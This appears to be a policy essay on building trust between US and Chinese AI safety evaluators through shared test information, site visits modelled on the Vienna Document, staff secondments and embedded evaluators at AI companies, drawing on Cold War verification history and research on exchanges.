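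*What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's AI safety institute and published by the country's industry ministry (ISED), recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. When a test contains instructions for making weapons, evaluators should withhold the questions but explain how they wrote and checked them. American and Chinese staff could use this approach to compare their tests of whether models help users with biological weapons. Withholding the questions would also protect the tests, since a developer that obtained them could train its model to pass.

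The post also warns governments about comparing scores. A model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly could plausibly score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions. A rival's score of 87 may therefore not reflect greater ability, but a nervous official could easily read it as a lead.

Information that is safe to share is usually weak evidence of intentions. In the 2024 pilot, the institutes discussed writing down their methods before a test and agreeing in advance on how to report bad results, which would partly address this problem. An American and a Chinese institute could each do this for a model made in its own country, using a test they had designed together, and neither would need access to the other's models. A government that expected embarrassing results would be reluctant to sign up, so a government's agreement would be better evidence of its intentions than another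 joint test of school arithmetic.

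## Joint visits

If two institutes agree to write down their testing methods in advance, each still has to trust that the other's staff followed them, and a visit is one way to check. Europe's armed forces have had rules for visiting each other since the Cold War. The fullest set is in the *Vienna Document 2011* of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia.

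### Who chooses what visitors see

The document provides for four main kinds of visit:

| Visit | How often | Notice | What visitors see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation of an exercise | Whenever one reaches 13,000 troops, 300 tanks or certain other thresholds | 42 days | A programme arranged by the host, with briefings and views of the troops |
| Inspection | Up to three a year in each country | 36 hours | An area the inspectors choose, for up to 48 hours |
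| Evaluation visit | One a year for every 60 units a country reports, up to 15 | Five days | A unit the visitors choose, to compare with what the country declared |
| Air-base visit | One base every five years | By invitation | Normal activity at a base the host chooses |

According to the OSCE, countries must also invite the other members to a second military facility once every five years and demonstrate any new type of major weapon they deploy. A chapter on contacts encourages exchanges between officers.

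Inspections are the hardest visits to stage-manage because a commander with 36 hours' warning will struggle to hide a division, although the OSCE says that hosts can keep inspectors out of some sensitive areas. The Soviet Union had opposed on-site inspections for decades because it regarded them as espionage. In *From Confidence-Building Measures to Arms Control and Disarmament in the Helsinki Process*, Kosaka (2026) calls the Soviet acceptance of inspections in the 1986 Stockholm Document groundbreaking and notes that several later arms control treaties copied the idea.

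Governments have found ways around the rules on observing military exercises. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, just below the number that would have required them to invite observers, but Western officials thought several times as many took part. A country also does not have to invite observers to an exercise it holds without telling its own troops in advance, unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

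Visits also depend on who controls the territory. By October 2014, 27 countries had taken part in 19 checks in Ukraine, but inspectors could not work in areas outside the Ukrainian government's control, according to Wikipedia's article *Vienna Document*. *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) recounts that Ukraine had invited OSCE personnel to dispel concerns about military activity there, but they could not enter Crimea.

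When Russian troops gathered near Ukraine in 2021, Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain. Russia insisted that it had no obligation to answer, though it let Swiss inspectors into the Voronezh and Belgorod regions. In early 2022 it stopped accepting inspections and evaluation visits, citing the pandemic. That year, nearly 30,000 Russian troops took part in exercises in Belarus that masked preparations for the invasion, according to Arms Control Today's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations*. Even a well-run inspection would have had trouble exposing the plan, because the officers escorting the inspectors may not have known about it.

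### After Russia stopped sharing

In a letter of 16 January 2023 (Ukrainska Pravda, *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE*, 2023), Russia's chief delegate at the Vienna talks said that Moscow would not provide that year's information on its forces. He argued that any Russian data would reach both the Czech Republic, which had suspended its own obligations towards Russia, and Ukraine, which had refused to take part in the exchange. In August 2022, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, had said that without trust, verification "actually becomes a source of intelligence information", which was close to the old Soviet complaint about inspectors.

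The argument was self-serving, coming from a country that had invaded its neighbour, but it has some merit. A country has good reason to hide the location of its units from a wartime enemy, and to hide how it protects its computers if it is worried about cyberattacks. Hosts will therefore judge a visit partly by who might see its findings.

Most other members carried on. Rosa Hernández reports that fifty had provided their data for 2023 by that February, and the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) describes many continuing visits and other measures, some of them bilateral. But Russia now receives fewer invitations. In a June 2025 speech, a Russian delegate complained that Estonia, France, Germany and Czechia had not invited Russia to observe certain military activities (Kravchenko, 2025, *Implementation of OSCE politico-military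 commitments*). He also cited reciprocity as a reason for sending no data, so each side can now use the other's refusals to justify its own.

The prospects for repair look poor. In June 2026 the OSCE's secretary general proposed that members replace the rigid exchange of old data with a shared, constantly updated picture of military activity, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control*. In December the head of Russia's delegation ruled out an independent role for the OSCE in any future system of conventional arms control, according to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026).

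### Scientists at nuclear sites

Scientists have sometimes had closer access to a rival's secrets than soldiers have. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons of more than 150 kilotons underground, but neither ratified the treaty for years, partly because the US government doubted that it could measure Soviet tests from abroad. American seismologists estimated the size of an explosion from the shaking at distant stations. The rock beneath the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better than the rock beneath Nevada, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an American test of the same size. Experts disagreed about how much to correct for this, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit.

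In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear tests at the test site. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for an explosion on 17 August, and American scientists went to Semipalatinsk for one on 14 September. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. The two governments signed new verification rules for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

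The scientists could keep using what they had learned after they went home, because a reliable measurement at Semipalatinsk gave seismologists a reference point for interpreting the shaking from other Soviet tests there.

Exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories ended badly. From the mid-1990s, scientists from Los Alamos and two other American weapons laboratories worked with Chinese institutes, including the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. They discussed how to guard and track nuclear material and how to verify arms control agreements. In Beijing in 1998, they demonstrated equipment for protecting nuclear material.

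A US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox then accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Its 1999 report also alleged that Chinese scientists had used their contacts with the laboratories to get help with weapons problems. The exchanges stopped. Several American scholars, including the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, disputed the committee's conclusions. Prosecutors never charged Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist at the centre of the public scandal, with passing secrets to China. He pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling classified information, and the judge apologised to him for how the government had treated him.

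A good record of every conversation might have protected people who had discussed only locks and inventories, though it would not have settled the argument about the warheads. An American who hosts Chinese AI evaluators would run a similar risk, particularly now that Washington has accused Chinese firms of copying American models.

### AI visits so far

In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based research group, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026), which summarises a Politico report on the trip, does not mention OpenAI showing the visitors any of its own testing.

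The hosts may have learned more than the guests. Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees Concordia's international work, said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. These questions are about intentions, and Concordia could not commit Beijing or any Chinese developer to slowing down, so the visit was more like a Track 2 meeting than an inspection.

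The visit became public in an awkward week for Chinese guests and their hosts. The United States and nine allies had just signed an agreement to secure the AI supply chain against China, and the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Companies that host Chinese researchers may have to justify doing so to Congress.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have announced any visits between CAISI and a Chinese testing body. Official contact between them on AI has so far consisted of meetings, and even the allied institutes did much of their joint testing by exchanging transcripts and code.

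Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, considers which of Europe's confidence-building measures could apply to AI. He thinks rival armed forces are unlikely to let anyone inspect their AI software, and that it is unclear whether inspectors could test it reliably. He favours demonstrations of equipment that uses AI. A country could show an armoured vehicle's navigation without revealing the algorithm or the training data, and might be glad to display its progress.

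Such a demonstration seems feasible, but it would mostly show how well a system works and reveal little about intentions. Miotto himself says that if a country sends an AI-guided drone to its border, its neighbours may care more about why it is there than about how well its software works. The discussions he proposes holding afterwards would be a better opportunity to ask about intentions.

### A possible visit to an evaluation team

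Suppose CAISI and a testing team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory agree to host each other for two days under the same rules. They could exchange written questions six weeks before each visit. The best questions would be about particular decisions, such as who can delay a release when a model fails a test, when someone last did so, and what happened to the model afterwards. The hosts would mark whether they will answer each question in writing, answer it in person or decline it. They would then have time to consult lawyers and developers, and the visitors would know before travelling which questions the hosts had declined.

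On the first day, the hosts could explain their testing software and open their files on models already released to the public. The visitors should choose the files, as inspectors choose the area to inspect under the Vienna Document. Suppose the hosts have tested 40 released models, eight of them carelessly. If the hosts choose the files, the visitors will probably see only good work. If the visitors pick three files at random, they have about a 50% chance of finding at least one careless test, and with six files, 76%. This assumes that the hosts' list is complete, which the visitors could partly check against published results.

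On the second day both teams could test a small model that anyone can download, using a harmless subject such as false answers to factual questions. The hosts would follow their usual procedure while the visitors watched, and the visitors would run the same test on their own equipment. The visitors could bring some new questions so that the hosts could not rehearse. If the hosts agreed, the visitors could also plant an error without saying where, like the wrong file name that spoiled attempts in the British hacking test. A competent team would read the transcripts and find the error rather than just report a low score.

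Like the nuclear experiment, this test could still be useful after the visit. If the hosts' instructions consistently produced scores five points higher than the visitors' own, the visitors could better interpret the hosts' published results on similar tests. The comparison would be less helpful for tests of hacking or biological weapons, where the two teams' methods might differ in other ways.

Some things would stay off limits to visitors, including model weights, unreleased models, companies' confidential data, details of the hosts' computer security and any test questions that contain instructions for making weapons. The hosts should list these before the visit, because visitors who are refused access to a room that was not on the list may suspect the hosts of hiding something serious, even if the room contains only personnel files.

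Before the visitors went home, both teams would sign a record in English and Chinese. It would name the participants, list the files they had opened and the questions the hosts had declined to answer, and give both teams' scores. If the teams disagreed about what they had seen, each would write its own version in the same document. The two governments have published noticeably different accounts of their AI talks, and a signed record would make it harder to do so after a visit. It could also help staff if someone later accused them of giving away secrets.

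### What a visit cannot show

Even a good visit would reveal more about a team's procedures and competence than about its government's intentions. Visitors could see whether the staff notice mistakes, keep proper records and understand the limits of their tests. They could not see how much computing power a developer is using in a distant data centre, or what it is training there. Because a model's weights are files, visitors also could not rule out that somebody had copied them to another building. The evaluators might be skilled and honest, but their government might never show them its most powerful model, or might ignore their advice.

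The scientists at Semipalatinsk had an easier task because they measured the size of an explosion, which was what the treaty limited. A joint test of a public AI model would mainly test the evaluators' methods.

Hosts can also arrange a visit to give a false impression. In September 2025 two US military attachés watched part of the Zapad exercise at a training ground in Belarus. The defence minister, Viktor Khrenin, told them they could see "whatever is of interest for you", and his ministry released a video of the meeting, according to TRT World's *US military officers make surprise appearance at Russia-Belarus ‘Zapad-2025’ war games*. The government website Belarus.by reported that he had told an official to give the Americans the best seats. The Pentagon said they were attending a programme for distinguished visitors, as Euromaidan Press' *US military officers attend Zapad-2025 exercises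 in Belarus for first time since full-scale invasion* reports.

Belarus was probably trying to improve relations with the United States, and the invitation was still some evidence of that. In the previous week its leader had agreed to release 52 prisoners, and the United States had eased sanctions on the Belarusian national airline. The visit was much weaker evidence of Russia's military plans. American attachés had last attended a Zapad exercise in 2021, about five months before Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus.

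Visitors to AI labs could be misled in the same way without anybody lying to them. They might meet and like a thoughtful safety team, then tell their own government that the other country takes the risks seriously. Officials who wanted good news could repeat this without mentioning what the visitors had not seen. Any report that goes to ministers should therefore list near the top the subjects that were closed to the visitors and the questions their hosts declined to answer.

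Supporters of visits can reply that a refusal is also informative, but this is true only if an honest host would probably have agreed. Consider again an American who is initially 50% confident that Beijing wants only security. If 90% of security-seeking hosts and 98% of exploitative ones would refuse to show an unreleased model, a refusal should lower that confidence only to 48%. If 20% of security-seekers and 70% of exploiters would refuse to say when they last delayed a release, a refusal should lower it to 22%. Visitors therefore learn most by asking for things that an honest host could show without much risk.

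An excuse can make a refusal harder to interpret. Russia cited the pandemic when it refused visits in early 2022, and a peaceful government could plausibly have done the same. But because Russia was obliged to accept visits, every other member could at least see that it had refused. If CAISI and the Shanghai team had only an informal understanding, either could let a return visit lapse without having to explain why.

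Visitors can learn a lot even from evasive hosts. In January 1991 American and British experts toured several Soviet laboratories. Their hosts denied doing any offensive work, but their evasions and some of the equipment made the visitors more suspicious. The following year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme.

Soviet experts visited American sites in December 1991. Ken Alibek, then a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that the trip convinced him the United States had no offensive programme. He also recalled pressure at home to report the opposite.

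## Staff secondments

A testing team can prepare for a two-day visit, but it would struggle to hide its usual practices for six months. Suppose the team faces six hard decisions a year, such as whether to recommend delaying a model's release. A visit of two working days has about a 5% chance of overlapping with one of them. A secondee on a six-month posting would see about three, and could find out whether the evaluators' warnings changed anything.

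A secondment also helps to show which of the hosts' concerns are sincere. Hosts will tell any visitor that they take the risk of biological weapons seriously, but a secondee who shares their office can see whether they stay late to finish tests for that risk or drop them whenever a deadline approaches. After some months, the secondee also knows the right person to call, who may not be the most senior.

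*U.S. Army exchange officers build trust, strength within NATO* (Darr, 2026) quotes Brigadier General Kareem Montague, an American posted to a French army command in Lille, as saying that allies need "a mutual trust that's only gained over time". Darr was writing for the US Army, which runs the exchange scheme, so the article is better evidence of what exchange officers believe than of what they achieve.

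### From selection to return

In March 2026 Australia and Canada agreed to help staff move between their AI safety institutes. The *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) leaves a lot to settle before, for example, an Australian engineer could spend nine months at the Canadian institute.

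The Australians would first have to choose someone the Canadians want, with a job to do, such as building tests for AI agents. Without one, the secondee would end up as a long-term visitor. They should also be senior enough to attend the meetings where the institute makes decisions.

Both governments would then vet her. The memorandum does not cover sharing information about identifiable people, so they might need a separate arrangement to share her file. It doesn't authorise the exchange of classified information either.

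Her posting would need its own written agreement. Each country bears its own costs under the memorandum, so Australia would presumably keep paying her salary, but the agreement should say who pays her rent, who supervises her and who owns the code she writes. Either country can leave the memorandum with six months' notice, which is too slow for ending a nine-month posting that has gone wrong.

A secondee could work on public models and on the host institute's own tests. Access to companies' unreleased models is harder to arrange, because developers may not have agreed to let foreign staff see them. As with a visit, the hosts should list at the start the meetings and files that are closed to the secondee.

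Reporting home is the most delicate part of a secondment. The two governments expect each other to treat information as confidential even when someone passes it on orally, perhaps even in a remark over lunch. One solution would be for the secondee to send her own institute a monthly note that her Canadian supervisor reads first. Her notes would be less interesting, but her colleagues would not have to wonder what she was writing about them.

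On her return, she would hand back her laptop and brief her own institute. Much of the benefit then depends on where she and her Canadian friends work. If she moves to an unrelated department or they change employers, the contact will soon be of little use, so institutes would need to send a successor before that happens.

### Promises to exchange staff

The first agreement of this kind was between Britain and the United States. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two AI safety institutes intended to "explore personnel exchanges". The announcements made this sound firmer. The headline of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised "expert personnel exchanges", though the text mentioned only exploring them. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* went further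 and promised to "enable expert talent transfers".

Neither government appears to have announced an exchange since. A short posting could have gone unannounced, but both institutes have publicised their joint tests and would have had little reason to hide a successful exchange.

Meanwhile both institutes changed their names and remits. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reported in February 2025 that Britain's would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. Members of the institutes' network still agreed in July 2025 to keep working together, according to *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025). In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed a wider technology deal that renewed the aim of staff exchanges in stronger words. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between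 the Government of the United States of America* includes "exchanging talent between the Institutes", rather than only exploring it.

But the 2025 deal was not binding, committed no money, and was to take effect only as the two countries made progress on a separate trade agreement. In December the United States suspended it. American officials were frustrated with British rules on food and industrial goods, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). It is unclear whether the deal has resumed. A trade dispute had stalled a plan for engineers to share an office, and the US-China dialogue runs the same risk while it is part of trade talks.

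Britain and Canada seem to have gone backwards on staff secondments. In May 2024 the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) advertised "a new secondments initiative". When the two governments renewed the partnership in October 2026, they undertook only to keep "exploring staff exchanges", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), which suggests the initiative was not yet working. Academics did have an exchange programme. Mitacs' *UK–Canada Partnership Creates Artificial Intelligence Safety Exchange Program* describes an offer in early 2024 for 35 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers to spend 12 to 24 weeks in the other country.

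Elsewhere the commitments are vaguer or missing:

- **Australia and Britain:** The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* announced in May 2026 that their agreement would "open the door to staff exchanges". The Australian summary, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), omits them.
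- **Singapore:** Its 2024 agreement with Britain has four main areas of cooperation, and staff exchange is not among them, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024). Nor does it appear in the European Commission's list of what the EU and Singapore agreed to do that year.
- **South Korea:** When its institute opened in November 2024, it planned to exchange personnel with five countries, including Canada, as The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation* reported. The agreement it reached with Canada in July 2026 provides for regular consultations, and Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) does not mention postings.
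- **Japan:** A joint text with Britain in "The World and Japan" Database (2026) promises closer work between the two institutes and a high-level dialogue on AI.

Small staffs are probably a bigger obstacle to secondments than distrust. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists about 30 staff at the institute, including part-timers, compared with about 60 at CAISI and 200 at the British institute. Lending one person would take more than 3% of the Japanese institute's staff, but 0.5% of the British institute's. The report also describes a shortage of AI specialists and limits on civil servants' pay. Its account of work abroad lists meetings, training courses and joint tests, but no postings. The institutes would need funding for replacement staff to make secondments possible.

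### Schemes that already work

Other organisations have posted staff abroad for decades. The European Commission borrows officials, known as seconded national experts, from national governments. Governments also lend specialists to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear watchdog in Vienna. The agency calls them cost-free experts because their governments pay for them.

| Scheme | Size | Usual stay | Rules on loyalty |
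|---|---|---|---|
| US Army exchange officers in Europe | About 60 soldiers in seven countries | Two or three years | They do a job in the host's forces; they do not represent their own government or act as a channel for technical information |
| Seconded national experts at the European Commission | Roughly 1,000 | Six months to two years at first, normally up to four in total | They must serve only the Commission's interests and take no outside instructions, although their employers at home keep paying them |
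| Cost-free experts at the IAEA | Dozens, depending on what governments offer | One or two years, often extended | The agency's staff may not take instructions from governments or reveal industrial secrets |

The American military exchange scheme dates from 1954 and also places allied officers in American units. It requires more support than a memorandum would suggest. Darr reports that the Army gathers its exchange officers each year for medical checks, training and briefings, partly because they work in isolated places. An AI evaluator working alone in a foreign institute would need similar support.

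Written rules cannot remove every conflict of interest, since an official seconded to the European Commission knows that a ministry at home will decide their next promotion. The Commission can tolerate this because the governments belong to the same union and the expert usually has no reason to harm the host. The IAEA is a closer model for rival states because American, Russian and Chinese citizens all work there, but they work for the agency, not for each other's governments.

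### Evaluators inside companies

An Australian or Chinese secondee at CAISI would learn how American officials test models, but much less about the companies that build them. In his September essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies host independent evaluators and give them employee-like access while models are still in development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea, and a voluntary accord Trump presented later that month encouraged it, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

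Anthropic went first, giving company hardware and office space in October to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can use roughly the same internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, but not customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can insist on narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the removed material. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need permission to publish.

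OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman pledged. One of the four organisations, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

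This rule would suit a secondee's reports home, because it protects the host from gossip and leaves a record when the host refuses. But other restrictions take away what makes a long stay valuable. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. No assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

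Employees may be cautious around secondees anyway. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them said they thought the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. The company disputes this. Whoever is right, their former colleagues now have a reason to say less, and Chinese staff working alongside an American secondee would have a stronger reason.

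Independence is another difficulty, because AI companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, but those inspectors answer to the government. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay and with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture would not seem to qualify under Anthropic's own proposal for regulation, which would require an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

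China's binding rules contain no equivalent, although Zhao told The Indian Express that a national committee has issued guidance asking developers to check safety during training. For now, Chinese officials can read METR's assessments of Anthropic, while Americans have nothing comparable on Chinese developers. The assessments may still be useful to Washington if they correct Chinese fears about American laboratories. If Chinese developers admitted Chinese evaluators with similar rights to publish, each government could learn about the other's companies without sending staff.

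### Postings between rivals

An exchange between CAISI and a Chinese testing body would be much harder than one between Australia and Canada, but it would give the side sending staff better evidence of the host's intentions. An offer to send staff proves little, because a government with bad plans would also want someone inside its rival's institute. Agreeing to host is clearly stronger evidence of good faith. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of security-seeking governments and 90% of exploitative ones would offer to send staff, while 30% of security-seeking governments and 10% of exploitative ones would agree to host. An offer from Beijing should then lower a 50% estimate of its good faith to 44%, while agreement to host should raise the same estimate to 75%.

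Rivals sometimes post staff to each other. American and Russian flight controllers have long worked in each other's mission control centres, and continued to do so after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The two countries run the International Space Station together, and neither could easily keep it flying alone. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have no comparable joint project that would force them to tolerate each other.

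Hosts would first question a secondee's loyalties. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so American hosts would assume that a Chinese engineer had to answer any question from the authorities at home. Chinese hosts would suspect an American from CAISI, because its remit includes evaluating adversaries' AI. Both suspicions could be justified even if the engineers were honest.

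Intelligence services also recruit people on postings. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who held one of the most senior jobs at the United Nations in New York, secretly worked for the CIA before he defected in 1978. A secondee could come home under suspicion without having done anything wrong, as American scientists learned after the Cox committee's report on China.

Seconded staff also risk being detained. In December 2018 China detained Michael Kovrig, a Canadian diplomat on leave who was working for the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, days after Canada arrested an executive of the Chinese company Huawei. China accused him of spying, which Canada denied, and held him until September 2021. An evaluator without diplomatic immunity would face a similar risk if relations worsened.

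Restricting secondees' access is the obvious precaution, but it may leave them little to learn. A Chinese engineer at CAISI would surely see less than Apollo sees at OpenAI. The Americans would keep her away from unreleased models, hacking tests and most meetings, and her colleagues would be careful about what they told her. Even allies cannot count on access. After reports that the White House had asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers, Britain's AI minister said in October that the institute was testing the latest ones. But he added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. If a rival's secondee would see so little, two days of well-chosen questions might reveal as much at far lower cost.

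Seconding staff to a neutral host would avoid some of these problems. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, where scientists from both blocs worked together on subjects such as energy. The Reagan administration stopped paying the American share of the funding in 1982, amid worries about Soviet spying, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the US membership and the institute survived.

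Singapore might be a suitable place for something similar. Its institute has already run joint tests, and an American and a Chinese engineer could work there for a year on public models. They would mark the same transcripts and debate what counts as harm. Each would learn which risks the other takes seriously and would know someone to call, but neither would see how the other's government makes decisions. Beijing might prefer a UN body, such as the office supporting the new scientific panel on AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) has a more ambitious goal. It lists staff exchanges among the steps towards a stronger network of institutes, whose work it compares to the IAEA's inspections.

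Any third body that hosts secondees would need to employ them itself. In the 1990s governments lent inspectors to the UN commission that was dismantling Iraq's banned weapons, and American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. In 1999 the Security Council replaced the commission with one whose inspectors were UN employees. Direct employment gives the host the power to choose, discipline and dismiss its staff, though some could still spy.

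Washington and Beijing could also openly post AI specialists to their embassies, in a role like that of the naval attachés who passed on complaints under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. An AI attaché would have no divided loyalty, because everyone would know whom the attaché worked for, and diplomatic immunity would prevent a case like Kovrig's. The attaché would see less than a secondee but could meet the same Chinese or American officials every few weeks, and so would know which official to call if an AI agent broke into a hospital in Chengdu.

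## Evidence on whether contact changes how a rival is seen

An AI attaché in Beijing would probably come to see Chinese officials differently, but not necessarily more accurately. No published study appears to have measured how AI exchanges affect what officials believe about a rival. When three allied institutes reconciled their scores on school arithmetic in 2024, they explained why the scores had differed but did not examine whether the American testers better understood what Singapore's government wanted.

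Research on other CBMs fills little of this gap. Herbert (2014), in *Lessons from confidence building measures*, looked for lessons that might apply in Yemen and found few public evaluations by donors. Most of the literature was advice from practitioners, such as starting with uncontroversial or symbolic subjects and keeping measures cheap and simple. This is sensible advice for getting enemies to meet, but a hostile government can easily make such gestures too.

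Better evidence comes from studies of students who lived abroad and officers who trained in foreign schools, and from laboratory experiments on lying. Most of it concerns people from friendly countries.

### Students who go abroad

People who choose to study abroad usually differ from those who stay at home, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the effect of living abroad. To avoid this problem, Jones (2014), in *Exploring the Microfoundations of International Community*, surveyed 571 American students from eleven colleges in December 2008 and January 2009, between the autumn and spring semesters. Of these, 286 had just returned from a semester abroad and 285 were about to leave for one. All of them had chosen to go, so the main difference between the groups should have been whether they had already been.

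The groups were similar in income, politics, gender and destination. The returning group had more final-year students, and Jones adjusted for this. The survey asked students to imagine that their host country had overtaken the United States in various ways, and to rate from 1 to 7 how threatening that would be. It also asked about their feelings towards their host country and their own.

| Question | About to leave | Just back | Gap in standard deviations |
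|---|---|---|---|
| Threat if the host had a stronger economy (1–7) | 3.22 | 2.84 | −0.25 |
| Threat if it had a more advanced military (1–7) | 3.62 | 3.25 | −0.22 |
| Threat if it developed the next generation of nuclear weapons (1–7) | 4.26 | 3.63 | −0.36 |
| Belief that its people share the student's values (scale) | −0.43 | −2.14 | −0.30 |
| Warmth towards its culture (1–100) | 82.3 | 81.5 | −0.06 |
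| Trustworthiness of its people (1–7) | 5.16 | 5.15 | −0.01 |
| Nationalism (scale) | 4.72 | 5.73 | +0.23 |
| Warmth towards American culture (1–100) | 72.4 | 77.5 | +0.27 |

These gaps are modest compared with the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers varied. If you picked one student from each group at random, the one who had been abroad would see less of a nuclear threat about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The nuclear result hardly changed when Jones adjusted for factors including destination and family income. With the same adjustments, the military result weakened and the economic one was no longer statistically significant.

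The students who returned from living abroad thought they had less in common with their hosts and felt no warmer towards them. The only sign of greater trust was that they were more willing to leave a laptop with a stranger in a café. They were also prouder of the United States, though no more likely to think it superior to other countries.

Jones suggests that the students had learned that foreigners can be very different without being dangerous, and calls this "enlightened nationalism". But Jones also suggests that they may have come home more confident that America would remain the dominant power. Either explanation fits the data, and the difference would matter a great deal for AI. An American engineer might come back from Shanghai less worried because the Chinese team seemed careful, which is a judgement about its intentions, or only because its equipment seemed old.

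Jones surveyed the students soon after they got home, so some of their extra warmth towards America may have worn off within months. Wilson (2015), in *Exchanges and Peacemaking*, cites older research suggesting that returning students are briefly euphoric at being home, then slump, then gradually readjust. Visitors' feelings towards their hosts also tend to change during a stay, starting high, sinking under everyday frustrations, and recovering towards the end. Visitors answering a questionnaire at the end of a two-day visit to an AI institute would probably be at their most favourable.

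In separate studies, Wilson and another political scientist, Emmanuel Sigalas, surveyed students before and after exchanges, mostly between Britain and mainland Europe, and compared them with students who had not gone. Some came home with more positive attitudes, but the changes were usually small, and others came home with less positive ones. Kristine Mitchell has challenged this conclusion, suggesting that something about Britain may explain why these exchanges did little to make students keener on Europe. Wilson accepts that the effect probably depends on the circumstances, and adds that people from countries that restrict information about the outside world might change their minds much more.

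These results conflict with Jones's less than they seem to. None of the three researchers found that students reliably came home liking their hosts more, though Jones found that students feared their hosts less.

It is unclear whether the students' fears became more accurate, because the survey asked about imaginary situations, which have no correct answer. A lower estimate of the threat was probably right, since most had been to Spain, France, Italy or Britain, which are allies of the United States. The students' beliefs about values would have been easier to check, because Jones adapted that question from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their own values. If French and American answers differed in the ways the students believed, then studying in France had taught them something true, but Jones did not make that comparison.

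A few students in the sample chose China, but each country had too few students for reliable comparisons. Perceived threat fell more for richer destinations than for poorer ones. Living with a host family made no significant difference, which is some evidence against the idea that closer contact always has a bigger effect.

### Prejudice between groups

Psychologists have studied contact much more than scholars of international relations have. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that contact between groups reduces prejudice under certain conditions, including equal status, common goals and support from people in authority. In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies and found that people who had more contact with another group were usually less prejudiced against it. The average correlation was about −0.21, so contact could account for only about 4% of the variation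 in prejudice.

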